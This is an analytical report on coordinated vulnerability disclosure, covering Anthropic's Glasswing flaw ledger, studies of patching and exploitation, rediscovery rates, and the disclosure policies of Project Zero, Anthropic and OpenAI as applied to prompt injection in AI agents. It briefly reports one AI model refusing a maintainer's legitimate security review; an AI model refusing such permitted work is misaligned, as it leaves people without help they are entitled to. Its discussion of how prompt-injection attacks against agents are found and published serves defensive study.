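Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source projects for flaws, and publishes the results on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. The projects' maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent of those reported.

The dashboard includes a ledger with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, and Anthropic reveals the details when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. A competitor could use the same technique to prove what it knew on a given date about a vendor's agent or its own, although it could choose not to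 register flaws it preferred to hide.

The harshest criticism of the ledger comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, is Anthropic's programme for giving partners access to Mythos. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixed flaws, with only 15 of those fixes appearing since September. It also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real.

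Some of this criticism misreads the figures. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that 217 counts only the findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic knew of 629 patches in all. The other 412 may be missing from that count because their details are not yet public. The 37,966 findings are also a poor baseline, because they are candidates that the models produced before anyone checked them, and maintainers had never seen most of them. The 94.2 percent applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and it includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that a maintainer may decline to fix.

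VulnCheck takes the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger don't measure rediscovery by outsiders. Some of the withdrawn findings might be bugs that outsiders also found, since one reason Anthropic withdraws a finding is that it matches a known issue.

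Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick notes, and KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws. KIberblick says it reported 120 flaws to 15 projects and that 80 percent were fixed, which it attributes to checking every finding and proving that it works before a maintainer sees it. It averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5. If the 80 percent figure is right, the number of reports a project receives from one finder can't fully explain the low share of fixes for Anthropic's reports. However, KIberblick may have picked projects that respond quickly.

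Anthropic hadn't responded to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported the criticism on 11 November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The dashboard offers a partial defence by describing the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, but one that lags because patches take a long time to create.

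### Why so few of the reports have led to a fix

When reports arrive faster than maintainers can repair flaws, the share fixed falls even if maintainers work as hard as before. Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list for open-source security, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May as 1,596 reports from Anthropic and 97 patches, or 6 percent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded from these figures that AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could patch them. Since 22 May, reports have roughly tripled and patches have risen more than sixfold.

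The newness of the reports explains only part of the gap. If all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39 percent of those flaws after more than five months, whereas the vendors in Project Zero's 2026 log fixed 80 percent within 90 days. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must belong to later reports. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, which would raise the share slightly.

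False reports also lower the patch rate, because they describe flaws that don't exist and so can't be patched. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without review by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything, and it warns that these may contain false positives. According to VulnCheck, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low in severity. If half of the unreviewed reports were wrong, the share of real flaws with a patch would be about 18 percent instead of 12.

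Reading and rejecting incorrect reports takes time away from repairs. According to KIberblick, curl responded to an "avalanche" of reports from all sources by accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public from 26 October. Too many private reports can therefore lead a project to end coordinated disclosure for a whole class of flaws, even if no finder chooses to publish early.

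The figures are even weaker evidence of how deadlines affect patching, because Anthropic hasn't always kept to its own. Maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to hurry for the next. In VulnCheck's June analysis, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published a week after VulnCheck's November criticism, Anthropic acknowledged that it still held overdue reports of high and critical severity and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

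Holding back may still have been the right decision. Publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws in projects with a handful of volunteers would have endangered users and probably wouldn't have produced many more patches. Publicity can push a company to fix flaws when it has programmers to spare but would rather use them elsewhere, but it can't do much for a project that has nobody to assign. Anthropic says it agrees a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends a project a large number of findings.

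### How much of this applies to AI agents

The patching studies compare flaws that finders chose to publish with flaws they kept private. Finders don't make that choice at random, which biases the comparison in two ways that adjusting for severity doesn't fix. If attackers are already using a flaw, the finder may publish early, but the vendor will patch it quickly anyway, so disclosure looks more effective than it is. If a finder publishes because the vendor has ignored the report for months, the published group includes a flaw from a slow vendor, so disclosure looks less effective than it is.

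Fixed deadlines allow a better test because the finder doesn't choose each disclosure date. Anthropic will shorten its deadlines in January 2027 and Project Zero in February. Researchers could compare fix times for similar products before and after those dates. But vendors are also getting AI tools that help them write patches, which may shorten fix times regardless of the deadlines.

The size of the effect is the finding least likely to apply to AI agents. The classic data are more than twenty years old, from a time when vendors prepared a patch, tested it on many versions and shipped it to customers. The vendor of a hosted agent can add a filter or switch off a feature within days, without waiting for a monthly release. If it would have acted within ten days anyway, disclosure would save only about six days, even with the full effect found in the 2006 study. Disclosure would save more time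 on flaws that require retraining the model, which takes longer.

For agents, publicity may affect whether the vendor fixes a flaw at all more than how quickly it does so. A model that measures days to a patch doesn't help much in studying that effect, particularly when the vendor regards the behaviour as a known limit of language models and never starts on a fix.

Researchers repeating these studies for agents would also have to decide what counts as a patch, because survival analysis needs a date on which the flaw ended. If an attack worked on 5 percent of attempts in March and on 1 percent in April, analysts would disagree about whether the flaw had been fixed. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a vendor before they agree that a flaw is gone, and has particular trouble with code that vendors don't ship to users or make public. Most hosted agents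 fit that description. Project Zero has decided that its publication dates will no longer depend on whether a flaw is gone. For agents, a researcher would need to repeat the same attacks on a schedule and publish the success rates, since otherwise the vendor's word would be the only record of the fix.

The findings about the direction of the effects are more likely to hold. Companies that make agents care about their reputations at least as much as the software vendors of 2001 did, and many have the same flaws as their direct competitors. The large companies also have paid security teams, so Project Zero's record is a better guide to what they can do than Anthropic's ledger. Small open-source agent projects are more like curl, and a competitor that sends one of them fifty reports with a 30-day deadline can expect most of the flaws to be unpatched at the deadline.

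## Studies of how disclosure affects exploitation

Publishing a flaw may get it fixed sooner, but it also informs attackers. Researchers have used decoy machines, intrusion alarms and antivirus records to count attacks before and after publication. Others have estimated how often a second person finds the same flaw, which indicates how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. Most of this work concerns ordinary software and was done before AI could write a working attack.

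### Attacks on decoy machines

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real users, so nearly anyone who connects to it is an attacker. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) analysed traffic that 14 honeypots recorded in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and counted attempts to exploit each one, finding attempts on only 44. Because they did this after the flaws had been published, they could also count attacks on flaws that were still secret at the time.

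They estimated the effects of publication and patching in three ways:

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes from one period to the next | 0.74 more attacks per machine per day | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that compares each flaw with itself | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Model that includes the time since publication and patching | A jump, then a gradual decline | About 31 fewer, then a gradual rise |

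Results from all three methods suggest that publication brings more attacks, but they differ on whether a patch then reduces them. A patch protects the users who install it, but attackers can study it to locate the flaw. The first attack came an average of 16 days after the announcement when a patch was released at the same time, compared with 40 days when there was no patch, which suggests that attackers did learn from patches.

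The figures in the top row contain an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day instead of 0.74, and patching has almost no effect. The counts vary so much between periods that 0.25 could easily be chance. The 31 attacks a day in the bottom row is also hard to believe, because secret, published and patched flaws all averaged fewer than one attack a day over the whole study. The study is therefore weak evidence that publication increases attacks, and no evidence of the size of the increase.

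Honeypots also record attempts rather than damage, and they miss attackers who target a specific victim. A decoy could catch indirect prompt injection only if it were an agent that browses the web.

### Alerts from 960 companies

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used much more data, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies (Mitra and Ransbotham, LSE Business Review). The alerts came from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper. The study compared flaws that finders had announced to everyone at once with flaws they had first reported to the vendor or to security companies.

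Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more companies, and it raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer total attacks under immediate disclosure.

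Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because defenders reacted sooner. Attackers give up on a method that has stopped working, so an early end suggests that companies had put countermeasures in place. But Arora and colleagues point out that a machine is worth less to an attacker once another attacker controls it, so attacks might also decline because the easy victims have already been compromised. These explanations are hard to tell apart because an alert doesn't show whether the attack succeeded. As in the patching studies, the flaws that finders choose to disclose fully may also differ in kind from the rest.

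The effect of full disclosure was larger when finders were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy periods. AI tools are making busy periods more common. A company that publishes a rival's flaw during one may do more harm than it would in a quiet month, even if it gives the rival the same number of days to fix it.

The same kind of data is somewhat reassuring about finders with a commercial motive. Some security companies pay outsiders for flaws and profit by using them to build protection for their own customers. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied two years of alerts and found that disclosure through such markets slowed the spread of attacks and reduced their number. But these companies have a reason to keep the details from leaking before their customers are protected, and a rival that sells a competing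 agent lacks that reason because it has no such customers.

### Attacks that began before publication

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that is not yet public. If such attacks are common and last a long time, secrecy protects users less than it seems to. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for zero-day attacks in records from 11 million real computers running Symantec's security software. They started with publicly known flaws, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and checked whether anyone had downloaded those files before the flaws became public.

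Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* reports 18 flaws that attackers exploited before the flaws were made public, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before publication, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. These durations are lower bounds, since an attack may have started before anyone in the sample downloaded the malicious file.

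The average of 312 days covers only flaws that attackers are known to have found early, so it doesn't mean that a typical secret flaw has been under attack for ten months. The method also worked only for malicious programs that people download, and it missed about eight known zero-days a year, including attacks through web pages, which are closer to the way attackers hijack agents.

For 15 of the 18 flaws, the early attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After publication, the number of distinct malicious files exploiting each flaw rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as an increase in attacks of up to five orders of magnitude, but they counted files, and an attacker can produce thousands of slightly different copies of one program. They doubt that copying alone explains so large a rise, but the number of victims may still have grown far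 less than the number of files.

Secrecy and publication may therefore hurt different people. A few skilled attackers can use a secret flaw against chosen targets, while publication lets less skilled attackers use it against anyone who hasn't patched. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that such decisions may harm poorer or less sophisticated groups more. A competitor that chooses the publication date is deciding which people to expose to more risk, without their input.

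### Exploit code released before the patch

A finder can describe a flaw without releasing exploit code, a program that carries out the attack. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied what happens when exploit code comes out before the patch. Of the more than 18,000 flaws that received CVE entries in 2019, they studied the 473 for which six sources had evidence of attacks by mid-2020, according to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*.

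Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that when exploit code was public before the patch, detected attacks came an average of 47 days earlier and companies were slower to install the patch. The slower installation counts against the expectation that a public exploit makes users hurry, but it doesn't test Schneier's claim that publicity makes vendors hurry.

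The researchers also compared how quickly companies patched with how quickly attacks spread over a 15-month period. Defenders were ahead for about eight of those months when the patch came before the exploit code, while attackers were ahead for 12 when the exploit code came first.

The 47 days may reflect earlier detection rather than a real head start. Security companies use exploit code to write the signatures that detect attacks, so releasing the code early could reveal attacks that were already under way. Cyentia Institute's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* gives both explanations equal weight. Its author had long criticised people who released exploits early and admitted a bias toward the view that early release helps attackers.

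A follow-up, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders. It estimated the shift at 98 days. The two studies, by the same firms, agree on the direction of the effect, but one estimate is more than double the other, so neither is a good guide to its size. Some of the early attacks may also have prompted finders to release the exploit code, rather than resulting from its release.

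*Responsible Exposure?* makes clear that its publisher, Kenna Security, sold vulnerability management products, which help companies decide which flaws to patch first. A report that attackers are ahead of defenders is good advertising for such products. It is less clear that Kenna stood to gain from any particular finding about exploit code.

For ordinary software, Cyentia's post treats releasing exploit code as separate from disclosing the flaw. The two are hard to separate in indirect prompt injection because the attack is text. A finder who quotes it has released the exploit, and a detailed paraphrase may be nearly as useful. A finder can still describe the result, such as an agent forwarding someone's mail, and hold back the wording until the vendor has a defence.

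### Most published flaws attract no known attack

The 473 flaws in the Kenna–Cyentia sample were at most 2.6 percent of those published in 2019, and only 6 percent of the 473 ever appeared at more than 1 percent of companies. The first report in the series, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, had found evidence of real attacks for 2 percent of published flaws. Exploit code existed for 23 percent, and a flaw with exploit code was seven times as likely to be attacked. Detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code was released.

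These shares understate the problem, since nobody detects every attack, but they still show that an average can mislead. If publication makes no difference to 97 flaws and leads to thousands of attacks on the other three, a finder should care mostly about recognising those three. Popular products with public exploit code are obvious candidates, and a leading company's agent would be one. A competitor that targets the market leader is therefore choosing the kind of product where publication is most likely to matter.

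### Why more attacks can mean less harm

An attack does harm only if it succeeds, and publishing a flaw changes both the number of attacks and the chance that each one works. Suppose attackers know of a secret flaw and make 10 attempts a day for 300 days. If every attempt succeeds, they break in 3,000 times. Now suppose the vendor has a patch and the finder publishes the flaw. Attempts rise to 100 a day but stop after 60 days, and only 20 percent of the targets are still unpatched. Attackers make 6,000 attempts, twice as many as before, but break in only 1,200 times.

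The result depends on the patch and on whether attackers already knew of the flaw. If half of the targets remain unpatched, there are 3,000 break-ins whether or not the finder publishes. If the finder publishes before there is any patch or workaround, all 6,000 attempts may succeed, which would double the number of break-ins. If attackers never knew of the flaw while it was secret, publication causes 1,200 break-ins that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

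The honeypot and alert studies don't settle when to publish, because a count of attacks alone can't distinguish between these cases. The studies suggest that publication moves attacks earlier and may increase them, but the harm also depends on how many users are protected by then. For a hosted agent, publishing even a day before the fix exposes every user, and users who hear about the flaw can do little except stop using the agent.

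Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* questions whether finding and repairing flaws does much good. If a program contains so many flaws that repairing one barely reduces the supply, attackers can switch to another. Rescorla could not rule out, from the data, that people go on finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found signs that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was running down. A later analysis with more data found that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had found.

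Rescorla's argument is stronger for agents if vendors block only the wording that a finder reports, because attackers can rephrase the attack. Disclosure has more lasting value if it leads the vendor to change what the agent is allowed to do, for example by making it ask for approval before it sends mail.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for a short disclosure window depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw during a long one. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent in their data, above earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. In both products, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

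Schneier had been defending full disclosure for more than 15 years by then, and a high rate of rediscovery supports that position. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* found a much lower rate the same year, using a private collection of zero-day flaws and exploits. A company that had catalogued flaws for 20 years objected, in a critique hosted by Flashpoint, that nobody could check RAND's rate because the data were closed. It noted that many researchers had the impression that rediscovery wasn't so rare, but it hadn't tracked rediscovery itself. The results may differ partly because the researchers studied different flaws. Many people search Chrome for flaws to earn rewards, while a private collection probably holds flaws that are harder to find.

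These results can replace the invented rates in the earlier model of disclosure windows. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues found that 12.57 percent of Chrome flaws had a second finder within 60 days. If the chance were the same each day, r would be 0.0022, and about 18 percent of flaws would have a second finder within 90 days. A 90-day window would then give attackers an expected 8.5 days of hidden use, and a 30-day window about one day. This assumes that attackers find flaws as often as the people who report them. Nobody has shown this, and attackers, unlike researchers, don't tell the vendor about the flaws they find.

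These figures are now out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improved. Three days earlier, Silvanovich had written for Project Zero that language models had raised the risk of several parties finding the same bug. Both used this to justify shorter disclosure windows, but neither announcement gave a figure.

Silvanovich also reported that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Rediscovery depends on the share of a product's flaws that each searcher finds, so a higher count alone doesn't imply more of it. If two searchers each find 50 out of 1,000 flaws at random, any flaw that one finds has a 5 percent chance of being on the other's list. If each finds 500, the chance is 50 percent. It rises further if both use similar models that detect the same kinds of mistake,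 which is probably the best reason to believe Anthropic and Google.

*Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes an April 2026 discussion between open-source developers. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that someone had found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed with the assumption.

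A company that publishes a rival's flaw early can claim that attackers were about to find it anyway, and outsiders currently have little evidence to check this claim. Vendors could provide that evidence because they receive reports from many finders and can count how often two finders report the same flaw, and how many days apart.

### From a public fix to an attack in minutes

Willison (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy as a Cambridge computer science professor and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes his experience in August 2026 with a flaw in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to communicate over the web. Claude Fable had found the flaw, and he received the report privately.

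Before studying the proposed fix, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for problems in the same area of the code. Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent then produced a working exploit in under a minute. He then put the fix on a public site for other developers to review. About ten minutes later, his web server began to receive requests that tested for the same kind of flaw.

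According to Cornelißen's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026), the fix became public on 14 August, more than a week before users could install the repaired version. Anyone monitoring the project could have used that time to build an attack. Delays of a week or two used to be normal, and Madhavapeddy considered them reasonable.

One case can't establish how fast attackers usually are. The timing of the requests may have been a coincidence, because web servers constantly receive automated requests that test for common flaws, and this flaw was of a common type. Ruling that out would require a comparison with ordinary days. Madhavapeddy also reports only attempts, not a break-in. His own test is better evidence because it shows that someone with a rough idea of where to look could have had an exploit almost immediately.

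That test also suggests that an often-cited result is out of date. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 flaws. As Madhavapeddy recounts, it exploited 87 percent (13 flaws) when given the published descriptions, but only 7 percent (one flaw) without them. At the time, this was a good argument for withholding details. By August 2026, a hint about the general area was enough for a newer model, at least in this library. Madhavapeddy's single success doesn't establish a success rate, but it suggests that withholding the description now delays attackers much less than the 2024 result implied.

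Silvanovich goes further and calls zero time between patch and exploit a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of how attackers behave. Madhavapeddy cites two cases that come close. Attackers tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, nine hours after the flaw was published, although nobody had released exploit code. Langflow, a tool for building AI pipelines, came under attack after 20 hours. For comparison, Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reported that attackers targeted a Fortinet product within six days after exploit code was released for a flaw catalogued in 2022.

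Madhavapeddy also cites an average time to exploitation of minus seven days from Google's *M-Trends 2026*, down from about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. A negative time means that attacks began before the patch. A few long zero-day attacks can pull down the average, so a typical attack may still come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked.

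The minus-seven-day figure and the cohttp case have different implications for a finder. If attackers already have a flaw before the patch, waiting leaves users exposed without their knowledge, and a shorter window would help. If attackers learn of the flaw from the fix, the danger begins when the fix's code becomes public. The vendor then needs to get the fix to users quickly, which a shorter disclosure deadline would do little to speed up.

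Hosted agents avoid some of this danger because outsiders can't read the vendor's code or study its patches. Open-source agents and the tools around them don't have this protection, as the attacks on Langflow show. Publishing a patch for one of them effectively discloses the flaw, whatever disclosure date the finder and vendor have agreed on. A competitor that helps write the patch should therefore keep it private until users can install it.

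### Attacks on agents after publication

Attackers pay attention to agents. In January 2026, Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot that imitated the gateway to Clawdbot, an agent that people run on their own computers (*Caught in the Wild*, 2026). The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending requests designed for Clawdbot's protocol. Fogel and Cohen work for the security firm Pillar, so they have a stake in what they report, but the speed is consistent with what others have seen in ordinary software.

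Their honeypot measured attacks on an exposed connection, which an attacker can find by scanning the internet. None of the attack counts in the studies above, including this one, measures what happens after someone publishes an indirect prompt injection, so a finder can't use them to estimate how many more users' agents would encounter a malicious instruction in the week after publication. The reports of criminals developing tools for these attacks show interest, but not whether a particular disclosure increased exploitation.

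Publication could have a larger effect on exploitation of agents than of ordinary software, because copying a sentence takes less skill than running exploit code. The effect could also be smaller, because the copied sentence may often fail. The old studies don't show which is more likely, since the attackers in them needed a program and the victims needed a patch.

Researchers could test directly whether disclosure leads to more attacks by searching periodic snapshots of the web from before and after the announcement for the published injection and close variants. This would count planted attacks, much as honeypots count attempts. Only the vendor of a hosted agent could count how often the agent read the injected text and how often it followed the instructions, by checking its logs. A rival finder would need those figures to prove that its publication date did no harm.

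## The written disclosure rules of finders and AI vendors

A company that decides case by case when to publish a flaw in a competitor's product can usually justify the date that suits it. A rule written in advance makes that harder. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a rule for flaws they find in other people's software. All three also sell AI agents, so any of them may have to apply its rule to a rival. When outsiders test these companies' agents, other documents apply, mainly the terms of the bounty programmes through which vendors pay for reports.

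### Three rules for publishing other people's flaws

Google's Project Zero replaced its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a fix. On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for reports it sends from 1 January 2027, set out in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline, and OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing.

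| Clause | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | No limit stated | Open-source software, and closed-source software it has authorisation to test | Open-source and commercial software |
| Deadline | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| Extra time | Only to prevent widespread harm to users | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing; more for unusually hard repairs | Open-ended |
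| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish without consent |
| Vendor doesn't answer | Publishes on the usual day | Goes to a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes on the usual day | May publish or inform a body such as a CERT |
| Full details after a fix | On the fixed day, or sooner if the vendor asks | Usually 30 days after the fix | Usually when the vendor consents |
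| Role of severity | None | Sets the deadline; the vendor's rating usually prevails | A disagreement can be grounds for publishing |
| Public record | Vendor, product and report date, soon after the report | A ledger of findings | None promised |

Suppose the report of the tent attack arrives on 1 March 2027 and everyone rates the flaw as high severity. Project Zero would publish on 30 April. If the vendor had authorised Anthropic's testing, Anthropic would publish on 31 March, or on 14 April if it granted an extension. OpenAI would have no set date for publishing. If the vendor fixed its agent on 20 March, Project Zero would still wait until 30 April unless the vendor asked it to publish sooner. Anthropic could announce the flaw on 20 March and would usually release the full details on 19 April.

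Anthropic's written rules set no date for sharing the full details of a flaw that is never patched. Anthropic aims to share "details" when the deadline passes and "full technical details" 30 days after a patch. For indirect prompt injection, the full details include the text of the attack, which attackers want most and other vendors need to test their own agents.

The companies drew opposite conclusions from AI's growing ability to find flaws. Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines because they expect attackers to find the same flaws sooner. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends open-ended timelines because AI will find more flaws, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair. Both predictions can be right, in which case any deadline becomes harder for vendors to meet or riskier for users. But OpenAI gave its reasons 17 months before the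 other two changed their rules, and the case for waiting has weakened since then.

### Whether the rules cover a competitor's agent

Anthropic's policy covers a competitor's hosted agent only if the competitor has authorised the testing. If an Anthropic engineer noticed a flaw in a rival's browser agent while using it without that authorisation, the policy wouldn't set a date for publishing the flaw. This restriction keeps Anthropic from searching rivals' services uninvited, but it also means Anthropic's promised deadlines don't apply to many of the cases where its commercial interest is strongest. The deadlines would apply to a competitor's open-source coding agent, which anyone can download and test.

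OpenAI's policy is broader, covering commercial software and flaws that staff discover while using third-party systems. It would probably apply if an employee noticed that a rival's agent obeyed a hidden instruction. The policy doesn't specifically mention deliberate attacks on a competitor's hosted service, although it allows "other methods as appropriate".

Project Zero's policy doesn't exclude any kind of product. Silvanovich mentions that fixes are hard to judge when vendors neither ship nor publish the code, which suggests that the team already reports some flaws in hosted systems. But a disclosure policy only governs what a finder does with a flaw, and can't give the finder permission to attack someone else's servers.

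Only Anthropic has a specific rule for findings that reflect a pattern across many projects. It aims to notify everyone affected before such a finding becomes public. This is the clause best suited to indirect prompt injection, because an attack on one agent often works on others. Project Zero normally reports only to the vendor responsible for the fix. Project Zero (2019) explains in an FAQ last updated in July 2025 that it declines requests to share reports with other affected organisations because sharing had led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. That practice makes sense when one vendor can write a patch for everyone, but no single vendor can fix all AI agents.

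### How much discretion each company keeps

OpenAI's policy leaves it the most discretion. OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent if it thinks the vendor is unlikely to act or hasn't been diligent, if contacting the vendor may be futile, or if publication is essential to protect the rights or property of OpenAI, its users or others. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy. If a rival takes four months to fix a flaw, OpenAI could comply with the policy either by waiting or by deciding that the rival hasn't been diligent and publishing. Because the policy requires consent by default, it also allows large competitors to be too patient with each other, as economic reasoning predicts they will be.

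Anthropic has less discretion, but its deadlines are still targets with exceptions. It decides whether a vendor has made enough progress to get the 14-day extension, and it can adjust the deadline for flaws that are exceptionally hard to fix. A vendor could argue that almost any indirect prompt injection flaw that requires retraining a model is that hard to fix. Anthropic promises to explain such adjustments "as appropriate", but the explanation may not be public. An outsider who saw one competitor get 44 days and another get 30 would need it to judge whether the difference was fair.

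Anthropic's deadline depends on a flaw's severity, and Anthropic generally defers to the vendor's rating, so a vendor can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. The same deference stops Anthropic from exaggerating a rival's flaw to shorten the deadline. Project Zero avoids the issue by ignoring severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This is a good reason to give severity less weight, but harm also matters when a finder decides whether to publish a flaw that has no fix.

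Google's Project Zero keeps the least discretion. It can delay publication to prevent widespread harm, and its policy lists five such exceptions in 12 years. The 2025 list has ten extended cases out of 2,103, and the ten seem to come from five episodes. They include the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, which the team published after 216 days, and flaws in Microsoft's Windows and Samsung's Exynos modems, so at least some of the exceptions helped Google's competitors. The team records the exceptions publicly, so a vendor that is refused extra time can point to earlier cases.

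### Why a fixed date makes favouritism harder

Under a fixed rule, an outsider can check for unequal treatment by comparing the date of the report with the date of publication, without reading the correspondence or guessing at motives. If Project Zero published an Apple flaw after 70 days under a 90-day limit, it would have to show that attackers were using the flaw, that someone else had published it, or that Apple had asked for early release.

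Under Project Zero's previous rule, which took effect in 2021, the team published 30 days after a fix if the vendor delivered one within 90 days, and it could allow a 14-day grace period if a fix was nearly ready. The publication date depended on whether the team accepted that the flaw was fixed, which is often open to dispute for an AI agent. Under the new rule, the finder can set a date without first settling that question with the vendor.

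Silvanovich explains that Google made the change because its team now reports so many flaws that negotiating over fixes and grace periods was becoming unmanageable, and it wants a policy that both sides can automate. Fairness wasn't a stated reason, but outsiders can also more easily check a rule that is simple enough to automate.

A fixed window doesn't stop a finder from choosing when it begins. Suppose a company has known of a rival's flaw since March and wants the news to come out on 15 June, the day of the rival's launch. Under a 60-day rule, it can send the report on 16 April. The rival gets the same number of days as everyone else, and the recorded dates look normal. Waiting carries some risk for the finder because someone else may report the flaw first, but requiring finders to report within a few days of confirming a flaw would be better protection. Anthropic aims to report "as soon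 as possible" but doesn't specify a number of days.

A finder can also use what it knows to protect its own products first. According to Project Zero's 2025 answers, only the team and a few engineers working with it normally see a report before publication, and Google's other teams don't get early notice of flaws in third-party software that Google uses. At OpenAI, by contrast, a member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product and alerts the relevant staff if it does. This sensibly protects OpenAI and its customers, but if OpenAI's own agent has the same weakness, the policy doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone that it tested or repaired that agent.

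Ian McKellar argued in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that Google benefits whenever it reduces confidence in a competitor's product. He also noted that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. In his view, Project Zero's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard.

### What a fixed date costs when there is no fix

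From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws in Project Zero's records within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60, or 3 percent, without a fix. With the same repair times and no grace period, 298 flaws, or 15 percent, would have become public before users had a fix. Some vendors probably used the extra days only because they were available, so the real increase may be smaller. The increase could be much larger with a 30-day deadline, since two thirds of the fixes in the team's 2026 log took longer than that.

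Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little for attackers, because a typical report describes only one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another flaw. It also found that letting vendors set the disclosure date was worse. Its researchers had done that for more than a decade before the team existed, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came.

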